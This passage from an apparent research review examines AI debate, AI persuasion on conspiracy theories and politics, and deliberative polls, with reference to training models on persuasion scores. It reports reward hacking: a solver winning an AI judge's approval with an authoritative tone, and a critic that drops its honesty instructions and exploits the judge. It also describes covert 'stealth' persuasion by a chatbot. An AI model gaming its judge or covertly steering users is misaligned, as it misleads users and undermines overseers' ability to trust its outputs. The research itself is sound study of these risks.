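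| Strong | 33.3% | 41.9% | 13.1% | 26.7% |

In debates, the true side won over people who disagreed with it at 2.5 to 5 times the rate the false side did. In consultancies, judges who were wrong switched only 1.3 to 1.6 times as often as judges who were right. Debate's benefit over consultancy was that fewer people who were right were talked out of their answer. It was not significantly better at correcting people who were wrong.

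Even a lone consultant was more likely to change the mind of a judge who disagreed with it when it argued for the right answer (75%) than when it argued for the wrong one (51%). But more judges started out right than wrong, so the consultants misled judges in 71 sessions and corrected them in 62. A model given a fixed reward for each changed mind would therefore have received more reward in total for wrong answers than for right ones.

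*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* describes a larger experiment with 507 participants, in which Claude Opus 4.5 was the speaker. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false general belief about their topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

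The gain from debate looks a little less impressive given where the groups started. The debate group began at 41.3% accuracy, so answering at random after the debate would have raised it to 50%, which is more than half of the improvement. The consultancy group started at about 50%, so random answers would not have raised its accuracy. Still, judges who were confident after a debate were usually right. In a sample that also included people who went on to discuss the question in groups, 61% were right after reading the debate, compared with 74% of those who were at least 75% confident.

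Combining verdicts helped further. When the researchers pooled the votes of small groups and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the question afterwards did not improve accuracy (63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after).

An opponent does not make people immune to style, however, as Liu and colleagues found in their detective-story debates.

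### Persuasion with no opponent

Most conversations with a chatbot have no second chatbot to object to what the first one says. Costello and colleagues ran four experiments on such conversations about conspiracy theories, with 3,996 Americans in all. Each participant was unsure about their theory, having rated its truth between 25 and 75 out of 100. Believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, so choosing unsure people made it fair to compare arguments for the theories with arguments against them.

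In both experiments, the AI was about as good at spreading these theories as at countering them. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. The second used the ordinary version, which moved people 11.9 points towards the theory when arguing for it and 12.9 points away when arguing against it.

The fourth experiment used newer models, and most of them moved people further:

| Model | Shift towards the theory when told to argue for it | Shift away from the theory when told to argue against it |
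|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception because it usually argued against the theory even when the researchers had told it to argue in favor. Belief fell by 14.0 points under that instruction.

Asking listeners how good the arguments were seems a poor way to correct the score when there is no answer key. In the first experiment, people rated the AI's arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger than its arguments against them (4.1 versus 3.8 on a five-point scale), and the second experiment gave a similar result. They also felt they had learned more from the misleading AI, found it more collaborative, and thought it no more biased. In the first experiment, their trust in AI rose more after it had misled them. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had picked theories they found partly credible,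 so an AI that agreed seemed friendlier and one that disagreed was challenging their judgment. But across all four experiments, among conversations in which the AI did as instructed, a combined rating of argument strength, informativeness, collaborativeness and impartiality was slightly higher when it argued against the theory.

Very large changes of mind were more common in the direction of the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it, and the newer models produced the same pattern. A score that counted only very large shifts would have favoured the true side. The scale may explain part of this difference. People started at 55 on average, so they had more room to fall than to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not rise by 40 points.

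Correction also reversed the rise in false beliefs. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, 99% sure after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, and 10% sure after a second conversation rebutted the false claims. Across the second experiment, correction lowered belief by 15.4 points, to about 3 points below where it had begun. But these participants were corrected within minutes, and had just read a notice saying that the AI might have deceived them. People misled outside an experiment would rarely get a warning or such a quick correction.

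The views people were willing to share publicly followed the truth much better than their private beliefs did. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. The case for the theory raised the share who would post in support by less than 9 points with every model. Costello and colleagues think people are more careful when their reputation is at stake. A score based on public statements might therefore work better for conspiracy theories, but it would probably also undervalue true claims that are embarrassing to defend.

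Results from quiz questions are slightly more encouraging. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers to ten questions while a persuader tried to steer them towards right or wrong answers. People working alone got 70.2% right. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answers they got 82.4% right, and when it argued for the wrong ones they got 55.1%. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, had smaller effects. People got 78.0% right when these persuaders argued for the right answers and 62.4% when they argued for the wrong ones.

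Measured as a net swing, Claude moved people 12.2 points towards the truth and 15.1 points away from it, a difference small enough to be chance. The truth has a clear lead on the persuasion rate, a measure economists use that divides each shift by the share of answers that could have changed in that direction. Only 29.8% of the answers were initially wrong, so Claude corrected 12.2 out of a possible 29.8 points, or 41%, and spoiled 15.1 out of a possible 70.2, or 22%. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, the shifts were 8.3 points towards the truth and 17.5 away from it, but the persuasion rates were 34% and 23%. The truth can therefore appear to have an advantage or a disadvantage in the same data, depending on whether the score allows for how many people could be converted. The higher rate for true answers may also partly reflect guessing, since someone who gets a trivia question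 wrong often had no firm view to give up.

Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers declined by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for right answers held fairly steady. People who stayed at least 80% sure of a correct answer while Claude argued against them became less willing to follow Claude afterwards. This is roughly what we would expect from Stafford's argument about unreliable sources, but the effect depends on listeners knowing enough to notice when the AI is wrong.

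Jones and colleagues show that the truth's advantage depends heavily on what listeners already know. Across their four experiments, it was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their original answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. As confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the chance of talking someone out of a correct answer fell from 82% to 60%, while the chance of talking someone out of a mistaken one fell only from 83% to 77%. So the truth did well because some listeners could resist a falsehood, not because true arguments were especially persuasive. Arguing for the truth gave almost no advantage on subjects the listeners knew little about.

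People also seem to need an explanation to tell right answers from wrong ones. In one of the experiments, participants who received no feedback and saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer were no more likely to accept a true hint than a false one (25% against 32%). In conversations without feedback, the AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong.

Some falsehoods are hard to defend at length. If a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, it reaches half its final size on day nine. An AI that had to argue for day five gave up 54% of the time, presumably because anyone can count the doublings. On 11 of the 30 questions, the AI arguing for the false answer never gave up. Irving and colleagues' premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie may therefore hold only for some questions, depending on how quickly defending a false answer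 leads to something the listener can check.

### What helps the truth win

An opponent seems to help mainly by making sure the judge hears both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares debate with an arrangement in which the judge hears a consultant for each side and neither consultant sees the other's arguments. Judges were right 77% of the time with this arrangement, close to their accuracy after debates. Either the debaters were bad at refuting each other or the judge gained little from the refutations.

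*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* supports the same conclusion. On programming problems and logic puzzles, a single independent critique gave the judge most of the benefit of a debate, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This is a problem for supporters of persuasion scores, who rely on replies to expose bad arguments. But it helps anyone who wants an easier procedure, because presenting two independent cases takes less work than staging a debate. More rounds did help in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), where the speakers were training against a deliberately weakened judge.

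The critic also has to know something the judge doesn't. The programming and logic experiments paired stronger debaters with weaker judges in five combinations. Debate improved the judge's labels in three of them, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges who stopped endorsing wrong answers. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. The researchers note that five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but the condition makes sense, because a judge who doesn't check an objection is only taking the critic's word for it.

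This may be why AI judges did badly on the science and technology questions in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Most of the larger models already knew the answers, so a debate could add little. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When the researchers told models to start from a true or a false belief, two of the larger ones improved significantly and most of the others did not. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the judges could not have known what was in the story.

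Adding more AI judges did not solve the problem. The researchers formed panels from copies of Claude Sonnet 4, told some copies to start from a true belief and others from a false one, and had them discuss the question after reading a debate. In panels of three, judges who were alone in having the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while judges who were alone in having the wrong answer abandoned it 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% for judges in a correct minority and 8.6% for judges in a wrong one. The correct minorities abandoned their answers more often even though they had been more confident. When the researchers required the identical judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

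Panels of different models did better. In groups of seven, only 11.1% of minority judges with the right answer gave it up, compared with 27.8% of those with the wrong answer. These judges also had different personas, so it isn't clear whether the mix of models made the difference. But a developer who used a panel of identical judges to decide rewards would risk reinforcing whatever answer most of the copies already held.

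A rule against lying can help even when there is no opponent and the listener knows little. In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its success in promoting conspiracy theories dropped by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its success in arguing against them stayed at 11.0 points. The share of clearly false claims in its arguments for the theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

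The instruction made the AI less persuasive in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the AI did not really do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the AI was 64% as persuasive as the same model without the instruction. By a rough calculation, these weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points by which the overall effect shrank, and the conversations where the AI did not really promote the theory account for the other 3.

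So a model whose individual claims were honest could still move people well over half as far towards a falsehood by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. The instruction also relied on GPT-4o being able to tell which claims were false. It could generally do that for well-known conspiracy theories, about which plenty of accurate information is available.

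## What happens when AI systems are optimised to persuade

Training on a persuasion score would use people's responses to make a model more persuasive, but few of the experiments on questions with known answers did this.

Yudkowsky's search-engine example showed how a score that works on ordinary texts can fail once people write to raise it. The number of facts in an argument could become misleading in the same way. Someone who has collected thirty facts about assisted dying has probably thought about it for a while, but a language model can produce thirty in a minute, relevant or not. If readers still find arguments with more facts more persuasive, a model trained to persuade them will supply more facts, whether or not its reasoning improves. Several experiments now show what happens in practice.

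### A reward for changing beliefs

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the closest existing test of a persuasion reward as part of experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed 707 political issues with chatbots. They used a reward model to pick a chatbot's most persuasive replies. With two open models from the Llama family, this added 2.32 points to an average shift in opinion of 7.3 points, making the chatbots about a third more persuasive. The share of their claims that were accurate fell by 2.22 points.

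The seemingly small difference of two claims in a hundred came from a mild test, in which the reward model only picked among the chatbot's drafts. The chatbot never learned from those choices, so it couldn't develop new tricks. All the drafts at a given turn also followed the same persuasion strategy, which is one reason the researchers regard the gain in persuasion as a lower bound. With proprietary models such as GPT-4.5, the gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that the reward model had little to choose from.

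Even picking among drafts can reduce accuracy, however. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems, then favoured the solutions that a weaker AI judge found most convincing. On programming problems and formal proofs, choosing the most convincing of up to 20 solutions raised the win rate but lowered accuracy. On visual puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points.

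Hackenburg and colleagues also trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points and hardly changed persuasiveness. So learning from persuasive examples need not make a model less accurate, though accuracy did fall when a program searched for whatever would persuade most.

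The largest trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy came from OpenAI's own training. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. The researchers believe the two versions are the same size and differ only in their later training, the details of which OpenAI has not published. A developer could therefore make a model more persuasive and less accurate without intending either.

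More persuasive chatbots generally made more factual claims. Models told to focus on facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions.

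The number of claims probably explains only part of the reward model's effect. The reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation to the Llama models' output, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. This estimate is rough because the 0.30 rate comes from comparing strategies, but it suggests that the reward model also selected for something the researchers did not count.

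They then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, instructions, training and use of personal information:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Average shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

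Multiplying the last two rows gives about 0.9 inaccurate claims in an average conversation and 6.6 in the most persuasive kind. Listeners in the most persuasive conversations also hear about three times as many accurate claims, so rewarding persuasion could inform people better while also misinforming them more often.

A model optimised to persuade could become less accurate because falsehoods persuade, or because it makes more errors when it produces many claims. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the inaccuracy is a by-product. When they told the larger Llama model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. Across all conditions, making more inaccurate claims was not associated with greater persuasion after the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The first result is weak evidence,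 because such a small increase in inaccuracy might have had an undetectable effect on persuasion, but the second supports the same conclusion.

If inaccuracy is a by-product, a developer could remove false claims without losing much persuasion. (The truthfulness instruction in Costello and colleagues' experiments did weaken the case for conspiracy theories, but accurate evidence for those is scarce.) But the finding also suggests that a false claim raises the score about as much as a true one, so the score would not train a model to check its facts. Someone else would have to find the six or seven false claims among 22. For an argument about assisted dying, the supervisor would also have to decide whether the true claims supported the conclusion.

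### Training with an opposing critic

Supporters of persuasion scores would add an opponent. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tested this in actual training with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which an AI judge's verdicts provide the reward.

The researchers trained a Gemini model to solve competition maths problems. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed the same throughout, judged each solution eight times, and the solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour. In the debate version, a critic attacked the solution before the judge decided, and received the remaining share. The researchers trained the same model as both solver and critic. They used the correct answers to measure accuracy, but not to set the reward.

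Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to win approval with an authoritative tone and unexplained shortcuts, and the judge's checks became shorter and more superficial. With a critic, the judge stayed about as good at recognising correct answers as it had been at the start. Accuracy reached a slightly higher peak and remained near it. For comparison, the researchers also trained a solver directly on the correct answers:

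| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also hears a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on correct answers:

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45$$

The gain is only 2 percentage points. The stability matters more, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

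The result depended on limiting the critic to between 50 and 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. Accuracy then collapsed, according to the general-audience version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The team thinks debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them. But a word limit may keep a critic from explaining a subtle mistake.

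During training, the critic stopped following its instructions to argue honestly. The researchers told it to confirm correct solutions and to object only to errors that changed the answer. It often conceded at first but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic told to attack. The reward could also override bad instructions, as when a solver told to give wrong answers learned to give right ones. A developer who rewarded a model for changing minds about assisted dying could not rely on an instruction to argue fairly, even if the model followed it at first.

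The DeepMind researchers contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. They suggest that the task partly explains the difference. The other team's solver could already answer most of the questions, so the team had restricted the solver's reasoning to leave room for improvement.

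In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, adding a critic repaired the damage on programming problems and formal proofs. An extra rebuttal from the solver helped on programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs. Choosing the most effective critiques made no detectable difference. In DeepMind's early trials, by contrast, a critic that didn't train along with the solver gave no benefit. These results may be compatible, because a solver has far more chance to discover a fixed critic's weaknesses during long training than when choosing among 20 drafts.

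*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* involved no training, and its critics could choose whether to agree with each solution. Where debate helped, judges accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. Such a judge would be useful in training, because accepting a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat its mistake, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. But a critic that is rewarded only for winning may start attacking right answers too, as DeepMind's did.

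The DeepMind experiments also suggest why a model can find it easier to learn to exploit a judge than to learn the task. When the researchers trained on only a fifth of the problems, the solver trained on correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The solver trained on the judge's verdicts showed a smaller gap in reward between old and new problems. The researchers think this is because a judge has similar weaknesses whatever the question, whereas solving a maths problem takes knowledge specific to it. The same could easily be true of moral arguments, since flattery can work in a debate about terminal patients or one about prisons, but evidence about safeguards for the patients doesn't help in the second.

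In maths, the DeepMind team keeps only the solver's first answer and discards the rest of the debate. It accepts that the critic may lie, as long as the pressure improves the solver's answers. In its view, people should design the rules of debate and audit the results, while AI judges decide individual cases. On a moral question such as assisted dying, however, there may be nothing to keep except the argument. If so, a supervisor would have to read arguments like the critic's, which by the end of training mixed real objections with quibbles about the wording of the problem and emphatic demands for a verdict. The researchers warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a plausible argument from a sound one on subjective questions than in maths.

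### How AI out-persuades experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The persuaders argued for British policies in text chats. The debaters chose the policies and did about eight hours of paid research, but AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters and 5.9 points further than the canvassers. Of the people who opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group.

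The researchers tried two ways of closing the gap. First, they gave 43 of the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. These debaters then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but the AI kept a lead of 4.1 points. Next, the researchers slowed the AI to about one reply every 92 seconds and shortened its messages from 294 words to about 55, to match the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

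With these limits, the AI made about 12 factual claims in a conversation instead of 37. Listeners' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them fell by only about 7. AI's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from the amount of material it can deliver, rather than from a better rapport with its listeners. (Because the researchers limited speed and length together, the experiment can't show which mattered more.)

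Whether this counts as manipulation depends on why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one that matters to a particular listener. In both cases, people would be responding to reasons. But they may instead take a long list as a sign of a strong case without evaluating the claims. The researchers say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right, and a conversion rate can't show this either.

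Listeners' suspicions are a poor guide to accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation with whether listeners thought it had lied or made things up (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A supervisor would therefore have to check the claims. At two minutes each, checking 37 claims would take 74 minutes and checking 12 would take 24 minutes, while the median conversation lasted only 14 minutes.

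Word limits helped in both this experiment and DeepMind's, even though one limited a persuader talking to people and the other a critic addressing an AI judge. A developer could apply this by scoring only short arguments, or by comparing arguments that make the same number of claims. This would put some good moral arguments at a disadvantage, particularly those that need several cases to show the listener what the cases have in common.

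Some of AI's persuasive effect lasts for at least a month, but most of it fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked people again a month after a conversation with GPT-4o, 36% of the immediate effect remained in one set of conversations and 42% in another. In the study that compared AI with experts, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If people had accepted the AI's long messages without thinking about them, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders'. Instead, at least as large a share of it remained, which is some evidence against that explanation.

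These figures also limit how long evaluators could wait before calculating a process-based score. After ten months, so little of the effect remains that a difference between two arguments would be hard to measure.

AI also outperformed professional canvassers at raising real money. Participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than people who had talked about something unrelated, while those who talked to a canvasser gave 7 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

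### Persuasion in ordinary use

The people in these experiments had agreed to discuss a subject at length, which chatbot users seldom do. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday use. They recruited voters in three American states to use a chatbot with web search and other common features. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of them into groups. For the next eight weeks, some used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The rest used an ordinary version, and some of the rest had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

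Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved views by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single overt conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the stealth effect corresponds to about 1 percentage point of support and the overt effect to about 21.

The stealth version had so little effect partly because it rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned the subject to only a third of its users. The researchers then gave everyone economic news and suggested topics for conversation, but 40% of the stealth group still never encountered basic income. Adjusting for people who never heard the arguments roughly doubles the estimated effect, to 0.068, which is still less than a fifth of the effect of the overt conversation. The stealth version's remarks were also brief, which probably made them much less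 persuasive than a sustained argument. It typically said 54 words about basic income when it brought the subject up, compared with 212 in the overt conversation.

Even with this restraint, users of the stealth version were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

A determined company might persuade people more effectively than Velez and colleagues did. They gave the chatbot hidden instructions rather than training a model to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study. But the researchers also chose an issue on which they expected views to change easily, and paid people to use the chatbot often.

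A supervisor who read one of the stealth conversations might notice only a brief aside about basic income. The pattern would be easier to see across many conversations, and Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could check whether a chatbot's answers to the same questions become more political. Reading the arguments with high persuasion scores would not be enough to detect this kind of influence, because no single argument has much effect.

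The small effect also makes ordinary use a poor source of training rewards. Suppose a developer compares people who heard an argument with an equal number who didn't, and wants the effect to be at least twice its standard error. Without adjusting for earlier opinions, the number needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{8}{d^2}$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. That comes to about 62 people for an effect of 0.36 and about 6,900 for an effect of 0.034. A developer would therefore probably collect the rewards in overt conversations, where persuasion is strongest, and then use the trained model in settings where people hadn't agreed to a debate.

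The eight-week result is less reassuring about people who ask a chatbot a moral question or join an organised discussion, because the subject is then certain to come up. Earlier in the study, Velez and colleagues tested a similar situation by paying participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version instructed to present social media favourably moved views by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version, and a difference of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted AI assistant in a citizens' assembly on assisted dying could therefore have much more influence than a chatbot that occasionally mentioned assisted dying to people planning a holiday.

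## What deliberative polls and group discussion do to opinions on moral questions

Most of the persuasion experiments paired one listener with one persuader. In a deliberative poll, people who disagree spend days reading, questioning experts and talking to each other. Advocates of a process-based score treat this as a model of how people can change their minds fairly. Most of these polls have been about policy, but some of the policies raise moral questions, such as how many refugees a country should admit.

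### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas discussing immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844 voters who answered the same questions but got no briefing and joined no discussion. Both groups rated 47 proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour).

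The researchers classified 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other, and most members of each party who took a side agreed with their own party's extremists. By the end of the weekend, the parties' average ratings were closer together on 22 of the 26. On 20 proposals, the change was significant when compared with the control group, whose views barely moved. Here are five of the 26:

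| Proposal | Republicans' average | Democrats' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.30 → 2.39 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 4.64 → 6.11 | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 3.26 → 2.57 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 2.68 → 1.35 | 6.82 → 3.51 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
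| Adopt a Green New Deal | 3.49 → 2.96 | 8.08 → 7.94 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Over one weekend, Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for the newborn bonds fell from 62% to 21%.

The two parties rarely moved towards each other. On 19 of the 26 proposals, their averages moved in the same direction, though sometimes only slightly, and the gap usually narrowed because one party moved further than the other. That counts against the idea that people were just conforming, since conformity should draw them towards the group's average. Republicans, for example, started out less supportive of the newborn bonds than the group as a whole, and their support fell further. Something must have pushed both parties the same way, whether new facts, better arguments or a slant in the material.

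People who began at 0 or 10 also moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this would happen in any repeated survey, because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, but the participants moved significantly further than the control group on every one. On a 100-point scale, Democrats' feelings towards Republicans also warmed by 13 points, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats by 14. Those who had started with the most extreme opinions generally warmed the most.

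Abortion and assisted dying weren't on the agenda, but Fishkin and his colleagues have run a few polls on questions closer to those, including the treatment of the Roma in Bulgaria and of Aboriginal people in Australia. In Northern Ireland, Protestants and Catholics each came to see the other community as more trustworthy and more open to reason. The newer American polls offer little evidence on such questions. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* describes one that brought together over 400 young voters in July 2024 to discuss subjects such as climate change, social media regulation and energy independence.

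### What remained after ten months

Most of the change in policy views did not last. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) combined each person's ratings of the 26 polarized proposals into one liberal-to-conservative score. Ten months after the weekend, participants' scores had moved a long way back towards their starting points, and the remaining change largely disappeared when compared with the control group.

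The researchers don't think this undermines the poll. They see it as a way of finding out what the public would recommend while the arguments are fresh, and they expect people to drift back once they return to their usual friends and news sources. That is a fair defence of consulting the public this way, but it is a problem for a process-based score, which might require a change of mind to last. If only changes that lasted ten months counted, America in One Room would score about as low on policy views as the AI persuaders, whose effect also mostly faded within months. An advocate of such a score who thinks the weekend's changes were good would have to relax the requirement or find another reason to discount the changes the AI persuaders produced.

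Other effects of the weekend lasted or appeared only later. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own political opinions worth listening to. They had learned about the policies during the event. By the following July, they had also become more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The event hadn't covered this, and they had been no more likely to know it when the event ended.

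Shortly before the election, participants also favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Differences between the groups before the event probably don't explain all of this. When the researchers predicted participants' votes from their backgrounds and prior opinions, including their opinions of the two candidates, they underestimated Biden's support among people with middling policy views. They attribute the gap to a "civic awakening" and say that in another election it could easily favour the other party. But Hewitt and colleagues' case for using deliberative polls as a standard depends on each camp accepting the procedure as neutral, and Republicans might reasonably hesitate to do so given this result.

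### Briefing or discussion

America in One Room can't show whether the briefing or the discussion changed people's minds, because the control group received neither. Fishkin and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that separated the two effects. People who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all, which suggests that discussion is essential.

Their suggestion that information alone can backfire and make partisans more entrenched now looks exaggerated. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) cites Wood and Porter, who found essentially no backfire among 10,100 people across 52 issues. A more ordinary explanation is that people don't read a briefing very carefully unless they expect to talk about it.

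Discussion also exposes participants to personal stories that a briefing doesn't contain. The Dallas sample included only registered voters, and so no undocumented immigrants, but many participants talked about undocumented relatives or acquaintances. Views on immigration then moved markedly in the immigrants' favour. Such stories can inform people about what a policy does, but they can also persuade through sympathy for one likeable person. Anyone using a poll's results to judge an AI's written arguments would have to remember that much of the effect may have come from talking with other participants.

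### Groups that grow more extreme

Discussion can also drive people apart. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie had 63 citizens of Colorado discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Each group came from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. After the discussions, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. The members of each group also agreed more with one another, and the participants from the two cities ended up further apart.

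*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that after discussion, groups tend to hold a more extreme version of the view they already favoured. This happens partly because people want to fit in with those around them, and partly because a like-minded group hears a lopsided set of arguments. Suppose each of six liberals knows three arguments for civil unions and one against, and no two of them know the same ones. At first, each person knows two more arguments for civil unions than against. Once they have shared everything, each knows 18 for and six against, a difference of 12. They could become much more confident without anyone tricking or pressuring them, and their only mistake would be to assume that the arguments they heard were a fair sample of those that exist.

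Deliberative polls differ from the Colorado groups in several ways that could explain the opposite result. The participants come from both sides, and the briefing, moderators and experts expose them to both cases. To reduce pressure to conform, the organisers collect final views in a confidential questionnaire and never ask for a show of hands.

Confidentiality probably doesn't explain the difference, because when Schkade and colleagues revisited the Colorado results in 2010, they reported that even people's anonymous opinions had become more extreme and more alike. The mix of people and arguments is a likelier explanation, but the two projects differed in too many ways for anyone to be sure.

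The Colorado result shows that discussion moved the groups in at least one city away from the right answer on civil unions, whatever that answer is. When two groups on a scale move away from each other, at least one must be moving away from the right answer, and both are if it lies between them. People in both cities may still have felt they had thought the matter through. A persuasion score would be misleading for the same reason. A model rewarded for average shifts in Boulder would do well by giving liberals more liberal arguments, and it could do equally well in Colorado Springs with conservative ones.

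### Moral dilemmas and abortion

Mixed groups don't reliably become more moderate either. *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates* (Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with the audiences of two live events, based on answers from 3,288 people in Buenos Aires and 582 in Vancouver. The scenarios in Buenos Aires were closer to contested moral questions than anything in America in One Room, since they included an abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy and sex between consenting adult siblings who used contraception.

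1. Each person rated how acceptable the action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were in that rating.
2. In groups of three, they discussed it for at most two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they could agree on one. The researchers told them there was nothing to gain by agreeing.
3. In Buenos Aires, each person then gave a new rating privately.

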